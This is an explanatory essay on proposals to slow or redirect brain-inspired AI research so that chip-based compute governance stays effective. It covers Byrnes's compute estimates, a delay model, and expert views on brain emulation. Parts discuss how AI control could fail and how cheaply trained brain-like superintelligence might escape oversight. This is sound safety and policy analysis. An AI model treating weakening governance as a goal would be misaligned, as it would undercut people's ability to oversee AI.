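# Slowing or Steering Brain-Inspired AI Research Before an Efficient Learning Algorithm Is Found

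## What would be slowed, and why it matters when

Brain-inspired AI research, which its practitioners often call NeuroAI, uses findings about brains to design AI systems, or uses AI models to explain brains. Part of its appeal is that people learn from far less data than today's AI systems do. A child learns a language by hearing a few people speak, while a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, trains on an enormous amount of text. Nobody yet knows how the brain does this. If someone worked it out and reproduced it in software, capable AI might become cheap to train, and governments that try to control AI through the expensive chips it needs would lose much of their ability to do so. The proposal is therefore that funders, journals and researchers should slow the search for such a method, or redirect it towards safer parts of brain science, while controls on chips still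 work.

### Algorithms, models and two kinds of efficiency

A learning algorithm is a procedure for improving with experience, and a trained model is what the procedure produces. In deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, a model starts out as a network of random numbers called weights, and its outputs are useless. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of data until the outputs become useful. One algorithm can produce very different models. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of a single algorithm that gets good at chess or Go, depending on its data and its reward signal, a score for how well it is doing (*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety: Two Subsystems*, revised 2026).

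The distinction between a trained model and a learning algorithm matters because governments can control them in different ways. A trained model is a large file. The top openly available ones are about a terabyte, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Producing a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the processors AI runs on, though a handful can run it afterwards. A learning algorithm is an idea that its discoverer can describe in a paper, and no one can take it back from the people who have read it.

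Algorithms also differ in how much data and computation they need. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of data or experience, and compute efficiency is how much it improves per unit of computation. A method can have one without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A reaches some level of skill after one pass through a million examples and uses one unit of computation on each, or a million units in total. Method B reaches the same level with only 100,000 examples but has to go through them 50 times, which takes five million units. B needs a tenth of the data but five times the computation, so a government that banned training runs above two million units would stop B and allow A.

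A discovery about how people learn from little data would weaken controls on chips only if the method also saved computation. Method B would do this if it needed two passes through its examples instead of 50 and used 200,000 units of computation. In this debate, people usually use "efficient learning algorithm" to mean one that saves both data and computation.

### What brain-inspired AI research covers

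Brain-inspired AI research is a broad field. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that covered robots and bodies, language, learning in humans and machines, and neuromorphic engineering, which means building chips that compute more like neurons. Some of the questions it lists bear directly on learning algorithms, such as how infants acquire language from limited data, or how a system could keep learning without losing what it knows. Others have little to do with learning algorithms. Neuromorphic chips, for instance, are mainly meant to save electricity, and a training run that draws less power has not necessarily used less computation, though it may be harder to spot from its electricity consumption.

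Those who want restraint worry mainly that this work could produce brain-like general AI, a hypothetical AI that can learn any task a person can and is built on learning and motivation algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes's test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

### Compute governance, and why it needs training to be expensive

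Compute governance is the control of AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Governments can use it to monitor who is training what, to ration or subsidise access, and to build limits into the hardware, according to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of them, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously. Governments can withhold chips from particular buyers and count both the chips and the operations they perform, and very few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most capable systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which has kept such training in large, visible facilities.

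Some of this is already law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the threshold's weaknesses, including that regulators depend on the developers' own figures. The United States had a reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new executive order revoked it, but US export controls on chips have continued to grow. In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced an extension of these controls to chips that customers use over the internet. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China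 and other arms-embargoed countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Barnett describes a much stricter, hypothetical regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set size, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and inspect one another. This would work only if dangerous models need large clusters to train and anything trained below the limit is harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A tenfold drop takes about two years at the low end and about seven months at the high end. Barnett writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.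 Byrnes guesses that a brain-like method would need about that much compute.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that compute governance can probably still work as algorithms become more efficient. Its reasoning is that better algorithms usually help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so the largest developers should stay ahead, and governing that moving frontier will probably be enough. Governing the leaders would address most of the risk that one actor outstrips all the others. It would give less protection if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, because others would reach that level later on cheaper hardware.

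Limits on chips would also do little to prevent the discovery itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on computation would dramatically slow the invention of better algorithms. This is one reason people who want to protect compute governance are also interested in research policy.

### Two parts of the brain

A plan to redirect brain research has to divide it up somehow, and the usual division comes from Byrnes. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety: "Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (revised 2026) proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life producing nothing useful and learns almost everything from experience, much like a network that starts with random weights. These are the learning parts of the brain. On this view, genes supply much of their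 design, including the learning rules and large-scale wiring, but not the learned content. The steering parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, make up the rest of the brain and work from birth. They run innate reactions, such as a mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape overhead, and send reward signals to the learning parts. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, a squirrel and a person may have roughly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the person's rewards social standing.

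This is a hypothesis, and evolutionary psychologists who think the cortex contains built-in mental modules would mostly reject it, as Byrnes acknowledges in *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. It appeals for research policy because studying each part seems to yield a different kind of knowledge. Working out the learning parts would show how to build a capable system, while working out the steering parts would reveal more about where motives such as kindness or guilt come from, which might help a designer decide what a powerful learner should find rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reaches a similar priority from a different starting point. It argues that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the surprises neuroscience still has to offer are in training signals.

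### Slowing, steering and the three levers

The general idea behind the proposal appears in a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a ban on a feasible and profitable technology would probably not stop everyone from developing it, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. His proposed policy, differential technological development, means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons.

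The definition is hard to apply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) says that well-informed people classify the same technology in opposite ways, each finding the answer obvious. Brain-computer interfaces, for example, might help people keep pace with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments a way to influence people. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. He also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

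Applied to brain-inspired AI, the idea yields two policies that are easy to confuse. Slowing means doing less of the research overall, whichever part of the brain it concerns. Steering means doing less work on the learning parts and more on the innate drives, so the total might stay the same or even grow. A funder can slow the field by cutting a whole programme without reading the proposals closely, but steering it requires sorting them one by one, and some are hard to classify. A study of the hypothalamic cells that make an isolated mouse seek company concerns an innate drive, and a study of how the layers of the cortex adjust their connections concerns learning. Research on the dopamine neurons of a young songbird, which respond when a note comes closer to the song the bird is copying, concerns both a reward signal and how learning uses it. Curiosity is also hard to classify, because Byrnes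 places it among the innate drives but treats it as something a general AI would probably need in order to work at all.

Three levers are available for either policy.

The first way to slow or steer this research is through funding. Public agencies and foundations can decline certain projects, attach conditions to grants, or offer more money for work on innate drives. These decisions are made early, before there is a result to worry about, and they can attract people to a topic as well as keep them away. Funding gives public agencies and foundations no control over a company that pays for its own research.

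Publication restraint comes later, once somebody has a finding. A researcher might delay a paper, show it only to a small group, or leave out details needed to reproduce the method. A journal or conference might ask for a risk review before accepting it. These measures can limit who learns of a result, but the discoverers and anyone who finds it independently still have it.

Norms within the field are the least formal way to slow or steer research. They include what supervisors tell students to work on, what hiring committees admire, and what colleagues regard as irresponsible. They can influence someone who has no grant and no plan to publish, provided that person cares what others in the field think.

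None of the three voluntary measures has the force of law, unlike the stricter proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit dangerous AI research and verify that it has stopped. Barnett, who works at the same institute, suggests that states might track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Voluntary measures need no treaty and can start with a single funder, but they restrain only those who choose to cooperate. Byrnes considers legal control hopeless for this kind of research, which consists largely of people trying out small models and posting the results online.

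### Why the date matters

Restraint of this sort can postpone a discovery, and the value of a postponement depends on when it falls. Let D be the number of years until someone finds an efficient learning algorithm, and E the number of years until ordinary progress in AI makes chip controls useless anyway. The controls last until whichever comes first, min(D, E). If restraint delays the discovery by d years, the extra time under working controls is

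min(D + d, E) − min(D, E).

As an illustration, if E is eight years and d is two, restraint adds two years of control if the discovery would have come in year three, one year if it would have come in year seven, and none if it would have come in year nine, because the controls would already have failed for other reasons. Once someone has published the algorithm, restraint can no longer delay its discovery. Barnett rates both continued algorithmic progress and new, far more efficient kinds of AI as almost impossible to reverse, whereas other threats to compute governance, such as lobbying by AI companies, can be undone.

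The calculation assumes there are strong controls to preserve, but so far they are only partly built. Ansari cites estimates that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. That is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work. A delay during that period could help largely by giving people time to finish the controls.

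Nobody knows D or E, and either may arrive without warning. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, and argues for measures that require little sacrifice today, such as tracking chips. Holding back brain research, by contrast, means giving up scientific work now, some of it perhaps medically useful, for a delay whose value depends on D and E.

The date when AI systems can do most AI research themselves also matters. All three levers influence people through the grants they apply for, the papers they submit and the opinion of their colleagues. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become far less effective once AI can take over their work, and AI companies are already racing to automate it.

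## The argument for slowing the search, and its weak points

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes makes a detailed case for worrying about this research. He argues that the human brain proves a far better learning algorithm exists, and that training with it might take about one gaming GPU. In his view, it would then take only a little more work to get from the first impressive system to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, and tens of thousands of actors could build one. The case for slowing research depends a good deal on which of these claims are true.

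### The brain as proof

The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm and the main source of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and they test them with toy simulations that have no practical use. Byrnes reasons that if one theory were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does what people do, including doing science and running companies. No such program exists, so no one has found the algorithm yet.

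Byrnes has a fallback argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit into the human genome, which is fairly small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Humans later invented farming and rockets with that same design.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that when he wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a long search doesn't mean the answer is complicated, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find. He expects people to discover the learning algorithm in much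 the same way, with language models as no more than helpful research tools.

Brains clearly learn from little data, but AI researchers may not be missing the cortex's method in particular. One commenter on Byrnes's post, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, thought machine learning researchers had already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suspected that the cortex does roughly what language models do and that the missing parts are elsewhere in the brain. If so, studying the supposedly safer regions could supply what AI lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that even a "new paradigm" would very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it may be less foreign to today's AI companies than the phrase suggests. In a later conversation, *Interview with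 Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes's estimate of the computation comes mostly from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal on average between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. Byrnes counts each signal as one arithmetic operation, so the brain does at most about 10^14 operations a second, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 he gives for an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card.

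Byrnes suspects that the true requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower. A program that runs the brain's algorithm directly would not need to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating the transistors in a pocket calculator. He gives a 75% chance that one such card could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

Training takes more computation. Byrnes estimates that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, or roughly 6 × 10^22 operations at 10^14 operations a second. *Foom & Doom 1* gives a lower figure of 2 × 10^22, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At the speed Byrnes quotes, a single RTX 4090 would need roughly 8 to 24 years, so training on one card within months is possible only if the real requirement is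 well below both figures. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

Both figures are far below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. They are also below the 10^24 cap on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports. Even if Byrnes were wrong by a factor of ten, such a run would still fall below the cap.

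Byrnes's estimate could also be off by much more than a factor of ten. In early 2023, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus for running a human-level system was over 3,000 times his. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the 2023 post, thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory involved. Byrnes originally guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. He raised this to 100 gigabytes, which doesn't fit, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, but he kept his overall odds the same. He thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's efficiency tricks and make up for it with brute force. The first brain-like systems would then need large clusters, and chip controls would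 still apply to them.

### From first success to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast about language models, AI developers put millions of person-years into the same step.

He expects such a small gap because he thinks a brain-like system would look useless for a long time. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to develop human understanding by itself, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero started from nothing. By the time it could do something that language models can't, its developers would have finished nearly all the hard work. They could then make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

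Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. Greenblatt expects early versions of a new method to work badly and run on big clusters, and thinks developers would combine them with language models instead of starting over. In Greenblatt's view, someone with a much larger cluster would probably have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-resourced groups. Byrnes's claim is broader and allows up to two years, so the 3% doesn't measure their whole disagreement.

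Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, the brain's method probably consists of many separate innovations, perhaps 20, each useful without the later ones. Researchers who found them one at a time would then get gradually better systems. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that all worked, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that the early pieces may well do something, but only things that existing AI already does better.

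If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous version would probably run in a large data centre that a government could monitor, so there would be less reason to interfere with brain research. If Byrnes is right, restraint has to begin while the research still looks harmless.

A slowdown would also have to come before the learning algorithm spreads. Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs, by the time Byrnes wrote his 2023 post. He expects that once the algorithm is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, and that knowing what the big data centres are running would then help governments only marginally.

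The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan relies on about 99% of AI-relevant computing power being in large data centres that countries can declare and inspect. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* noted that the plan largely ignores small labs that might find a method needing little computation. The commenter mostly thought this was reasonable, arguing that about 90% of past algorithmic progress had depended on scale, but called it an important point of disagreement.

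Byrnes says he desperately hopes that the people looking for the algorithm keep failing, but he doesn't propose restricting their research. He calls regulating their toy models so unlikely that "it's a waste of time to even talk about it", and he can't imagine a government treating such papers like nuclear secrets. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway before a court struck the restrictions down. He thinks warning people about risks from AI other than language models would help slightly. One commenter suggested asking the researchers to work on something else, which might have a little more than zero effect.

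Nielsen is less pessimistic about slowing technologies without a ban. He thinks public opposition probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. But a reactor is very expensive and hard to hide, while a researcher can test a small learning algorithm on a laptop.

### How much delay restraint could buy

A simple model shows what the result depends on. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that each year there is a constant chance λ that someone finds an efficient learning algorithm. The average wait is then 1/λ. Let s, the neuroscience share, be the fraction of that chance that comes from the research being restrained, and let r, the replacement rate, be the fraction of the restrained research that others carry out instead. Restraint removes λs from the yearly chance, and replacement puts back a fraction r of what was removed,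 so the chance falls by λs(1 − r). The average wait becomes

1 / (λ(1 − s(1 − r))).

If λ is 0.05, the average wait without restraint is 20 years. This roughly fits Byrnes's guess of "probably 5 to 25 years", since about half of the probability falls in that range. With s = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the yearly chance drops to 0.0425 and the average wait rises to 23.5 years. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the average wait rises only to 20.4 years.

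Even the figure of 3.5 extra years overstates how much restraint would help preserve chip controls. An average wait of 20 years includes many futures in which nobody finds the algorithm for 30 or 50 years. Restraint lengthens the wait most in those futures, long after the controls may have failed for other reasons. If ordinary AI progress makes the controls useless in year eight, restraint adds much less than 3.5 years of working controls.

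| s | r | Average wait | Extra time under controls that fail in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 20.4 years | about a week |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 23.5 years | about two months |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 33.3 years | about six months |

These are averages, and in most cases restraint would make no difference before year eight. In the middle row, it lowers the chance of a discovery by year eight from about a third to 29%. Someone who thinks such a discovery would be catastrophic might still want that reduction.

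The model leaves out a lot. It treats the contributions of neuroscience and machine learning as separate, but a finding about the cortex might be useless until a programmer tries it, and a machine learning experiment might only make sense after a finding about the cortex. It also doesn't account for catching up. If a funder lifts its restrictions after ten years, researchers might do the postponed work quickly with better tools. The values of s and r could change over time; for instance, a restriction might drive neuroscientists into AI companies, which would raise r. Past restrictions on research funding give some idea of how large r can be.

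The assumption that λ is constant is probably the worst one. If computing gets cheaper or AI takes over more of the research, the yearly chance will rise, and the same restraint will cause a shorter delay. Forethought's related argument is that many past improvements to language models saved proportionally more computation in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 1/6 of the computation of an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, but only about 1/28 in runs of 10^17. As companies train larger models, improvements of this kind become hard to miss, even for someone who implements them badly. Forethought concludes that restraining algorithm research would work less well than people thought if training runs keep growing, and would be less necessary if governments cap them.

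Byrnes doubts that any of this carries over to brain-like AI. In a July 2026 note summarising his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he attributes the many improvements in language models to their reliance on data and computation, a reliance that a brain-like method wouldn't share. If he is right, a cap on training runs can't substitute for restraint in research, because the method would need far less computation than the cap allows.

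### Whether a later discovery would be worse

Chips get cheaper every year, so if an efficient learning algorithm is found later, more people will be able to afford to use it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10^23 operations of computation. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. At that rate the price halves about every 22 months, and a delay of 3.5 years would cut it to around $53,000. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023, writing that "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination".

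Byrnes replies that it is too late for this to matter much, because the world already has plenty of chips that could run such a system. His reply depends on his estimate of the computation needed. At his figure of 2 × 10^22 operations, the commenter's prices imply that training would cost about $13,000 in 2025, so thousands of groups could afford it with or without a delay. If the method needed 10^26 operations instead, a run would cost about $67 million, and a 3.5-year delay would lower that to about $18 million, which many more companies and governments could afford. The objection is therefore strongest if Byrnes is wrong that training would be cheap, which is also when chip controls would still be useful after the discovery.

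A late discovery might also cause a bigger jump. According to Forethought's work on scale, an improvement that saves a factor of 3 in compute today could save a factor of 100 when companies can apply it in much larger runs. A delay would have to produce benefits that justify this risk, such as finished chip controls or better safety methods.

Existing research also limits what restraint can do, because nobody can withdraw papers that are already published. Byrnes describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers, a round number for the existing literature on how the brain works in detail. He uses it to explain why progress would be quick once someone understands the basic method, because developers who got stuck could look up how the brain handles the problem. But if those papers already contain enough clues, a machine learning researcher could find the algorithm without any new neuroscience.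 In the model, s should exclude the part of the yearly chance that comes from discoveries made this way.

On the other hand, the papers have been available for years and nobody has managed it. Byrnes thinks the missing piece is a broad outline of how the cortex learns. If he is right, restraint would do the most good if it applied to attempts at that outline, such as theories of the cortical layers and programs that test them. Withholding another detailed measurement would achieve little by comparison, although it would keep the stock of published measurements from growing.

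### Choosing what to slow, and the price of waiting

Holding back research on particular topics requires someone to decide which ones are dangerous, so Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones apply. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it seems purely defensive. Geoengineering could limit climate change, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen worries that funders who mean to support protective technology will create more problems than they solve.

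Descriptions of the research don't help funders much in identifying risky work. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does the riskiest work describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness", and that most of them are sincere. A grant reviewer who looked for those words would approve the wrong projects. Nielsen suggests that funders reassess their choices regularly and get independent opinions from people with different backgrounds. They could also study which past technologies had surprising effects. Another option is to restrict only the clearest cases, but this would make s smaller and the delay shorter.

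Slowing the search would also delay its benefits. An efficient learning algorithm could make useful AI affordable to people who will never own a data centre, and research on how the brain learns may help patients. Nielsen thinks societies may already have accepted slower growth since about 1970 in exchange for better ways of handling risk, but he also fears that a culture that puts safety above everything else would harm itself in the long run. One partial answer is that today's AI still has a lot to offer. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* argues that even if AI stopped improving now, its effects over the next 20 years would be on the scale of the internet's.

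Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on its purpose. If it is meant only to preserve chip controls, the benefit seems too small. In the middle row of the table, people wait an average of 3.5 years longer for whatever good the algorithm would do, and get about two more months of working controls. Byrnes, however, thinks chip controls are of little use against brain-like AI. He wants the delay because he thinks researchers need as long as possible to work out how to give such a system good motives, and that they are making progress but are "nowhere near ready". All 3.5 years could help with that, if enough people spend them working on the problem.

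## Expert judgement on whether brain-like AI would be a safer route

Byrnes wants a delay because nobody yet knows how to give a brain-like system good motives. Others have argued that AI modelled on people would be safer than the alternatives. If they are right, slowing its development could do harm by letting a more dangerous kind of AI arrive first.

Much of this argument has been about whole brain emulation, simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes between emulation, AI that loosely follows the brain's principles, and AI built from the ground up. An emulation would be a copy of a person, ideally with that person's memories and character. A brain-like general AI would share only the brain's way of learning, and its motives would depend on what its designers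 put in. An expert could therefore consider one safe and the other dangerous.

### The 2009 poll and the 2011 workshop

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" thought emulation would make the arrival of general AI safer. The summit was a yearly conference run by the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

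Salamon suggests three ways brain emulation might help. We know a good deal about human psychology, so people could carefully choose whom to emulate and design institutions that give emulations good incentives. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, making it easier for them to monitor later, less human kinds of AI. They could also do a great deal of thinking per unit of computing power, so the next generation of AI might come from theoretical understanding instead of brute force.

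After the 2011 summit, the institute held a two-day workshop on whether humanity should speed up the technology needed for emulation. The participants' collective best guess was that it shouldn't, even though they put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI not based on emulation came first. They reached this view because they thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. They also thought brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before emulation.

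The two groups may not have disagreed, because a finished emulation could be safer than other AI even if trying to build one makes things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome has a 30% chance if emulation comes first and a 14% chance otherwise, and that a big research push raises the chance of emulation coming first from 5% to 10%. The push then improves the overall odds of a good outcome by 0.8 percentage points, but that gain disappears if the push also speeds up other AI enough to lower the 14% to 13%.

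The institute accepted that the timing argument also counted against speeding up AI built from the ground up. The workshop's advice therefore supports slowing AI in general more than it supports preferring one route over another.

Neither result is strong evidence of the real odds. People who attend a Singularity Summit already take superintelligence seriously, and some have built careers on it. They were judging events that had never happened, so nobody had a record of past successes. Two days of discussion also tend to make people's estimates less independent. According to the workshop's report, its method of collecting opinions had many flaws, and readers asked whether the 14% included futures that were only partly good.

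A single percentage can also reflect very different ideas about the future. In a 2011 poll, the Future of Humanity Institute asked conference attendees to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. One answer was just "No," while others included winning an Oxford Union-style debate and emulating a dog.

The results of expert votes also depend on who is invited. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes a meeting where about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders voted on several approaches to making AI safe with the help of neurotechnology. The guests included people from AI safety groups, but also from Carboncopies, Nectome and E11 Bio, which work on emulation, brain preservation and brain mapping. Such a vote can show which projects look promising to people who already like the idea, but it can't settle whether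 anyone should pursue emulation at all.

Such meetings are more useful for the reasons people give, especially when enthusiasts raise a problem with their own project. The organisers' page for Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) calls emulation "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It also mentions earlier concerns that the neuroscience involved might make AI more capable without making it safer, and says people had not reached a consensus on this.

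### Bostrom's doubts about emulation

Bostrom discussed the possible benefits of brain emulation and his concerns about it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three supposed benefits and his doubts about each.

One argument that brain emulations would be safer is that we understand how people behave, so we'd know what to expect from an emulation. But its owners could modify it, and we know much less about how a modified mind would act. AI built from scratch could also be designed to be easy to understand.

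Another argument for safety is that an emulation would inherit human values. Bostrom points out that copying someone's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so a developer could have a useful worker before having a trustworthy one. Even an accurate copy might treat others badly, since people often do.

Finally, emulation might lead to a slower transition, with more time to react, though Bostrom isn't sure it would. A slower transition would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which he considers dangerous as well.

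Emulations might also build a different kind of AI, in which case the world would have to survive two transitions. The second might be easier, because emulations would already think fast and the gap between them and the new AI would be smaller. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but is unsure about the total risk. The case for promoting emulation is stronger if one is pessimistic about people's ability to control AI without help, and if one expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

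All of this assumes that emulation succeeds. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom describes emulation as preserving a brain, slicing it thinly, imaging the slices under microscopes, using software to trace the connections, and combining the resulting map with models of each type of neuron. He thinks this work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI with parts borrowed from the brain, well before it produced even a distorted copy of a person. He considers neuromorphic AI a bad route because programmers could succeed in building it without really understanding it. He compares this to copying a classmate's exam answers, and would prefer AI that people work out mathematically from first principles.

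That comparison is now dated because today's leading systems are language models, which nobody worked out from first principles and whose inner workings researchers only partly understand. Bostrom's complaint about brain-inspired AI also applies to them, so it is a weaker reason than it was in 2014 to prefer the main alternative.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends the spillover argument. Its author thinks a true emulation would be a great help, but solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad because AI developers could use the partial results. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron might already count as such a partial solution. Researchers would be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, and it is easier to train a replacement part that works than one that works the way the human part does. The result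 might resemble a human for 30 seconds at a time but slowly drift into something else. The author, who admits to not being an expert in neuroscience, thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. The argument therefore applies to projects that aim at emulation, with a tentative exception for connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which.

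### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Whole brain emulation can be a safer route only if it arrives before the AI it is meant to replace, and that now looks unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) notes that scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. The best simulation reproduces basic movement but can't learn. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and scanning a brain would destroy it. The author thinks that even if general AI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

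The hardest part may be working out how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Small chemical differences greatly affect these changes, as antidepressants and lost sleep show. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might start out like the original person but develop a different personality, as if it had been on a drug for years. This makes Bostrom's doubt about inherited values more serious, because the problem might not show up in a short test.

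The same analysis suggests that the spillover is small. It estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day, mostly because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. In the model from the previous section, this corresponds to a low value of s, the neuroscience share. If the estimate is right, funding emulation does little harm, but cutting the funding would also delay general AI very little. The estimate would be far too low if Byrnes is right that one discovery about the cortex could matter more than years of ordinary progress.

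The author estimates that running an emulation at human speed would also take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mainly because its trillions of connections have to fit in memory. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like program could probably run on one gaming graphics card. Controls on chips would therefore still cover emulations, but not the system that most worries Byrnes.

### Two designs for a brain-like system's motives

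Emulation will probably come too late, so the safety of brain-like AI is more relevant. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety: Two Paths Forward*, Byrnes describes two designs, which might overlap.

In what he calls "controlled AGI", designers choose goals for the system and try to instill them. In "social-instinct AGI", they build in something like the innate drives behind human compassion and the wish to fit in, and the system develops its particular goals through experience. The second approach requires finding out how those drives work in the brain.

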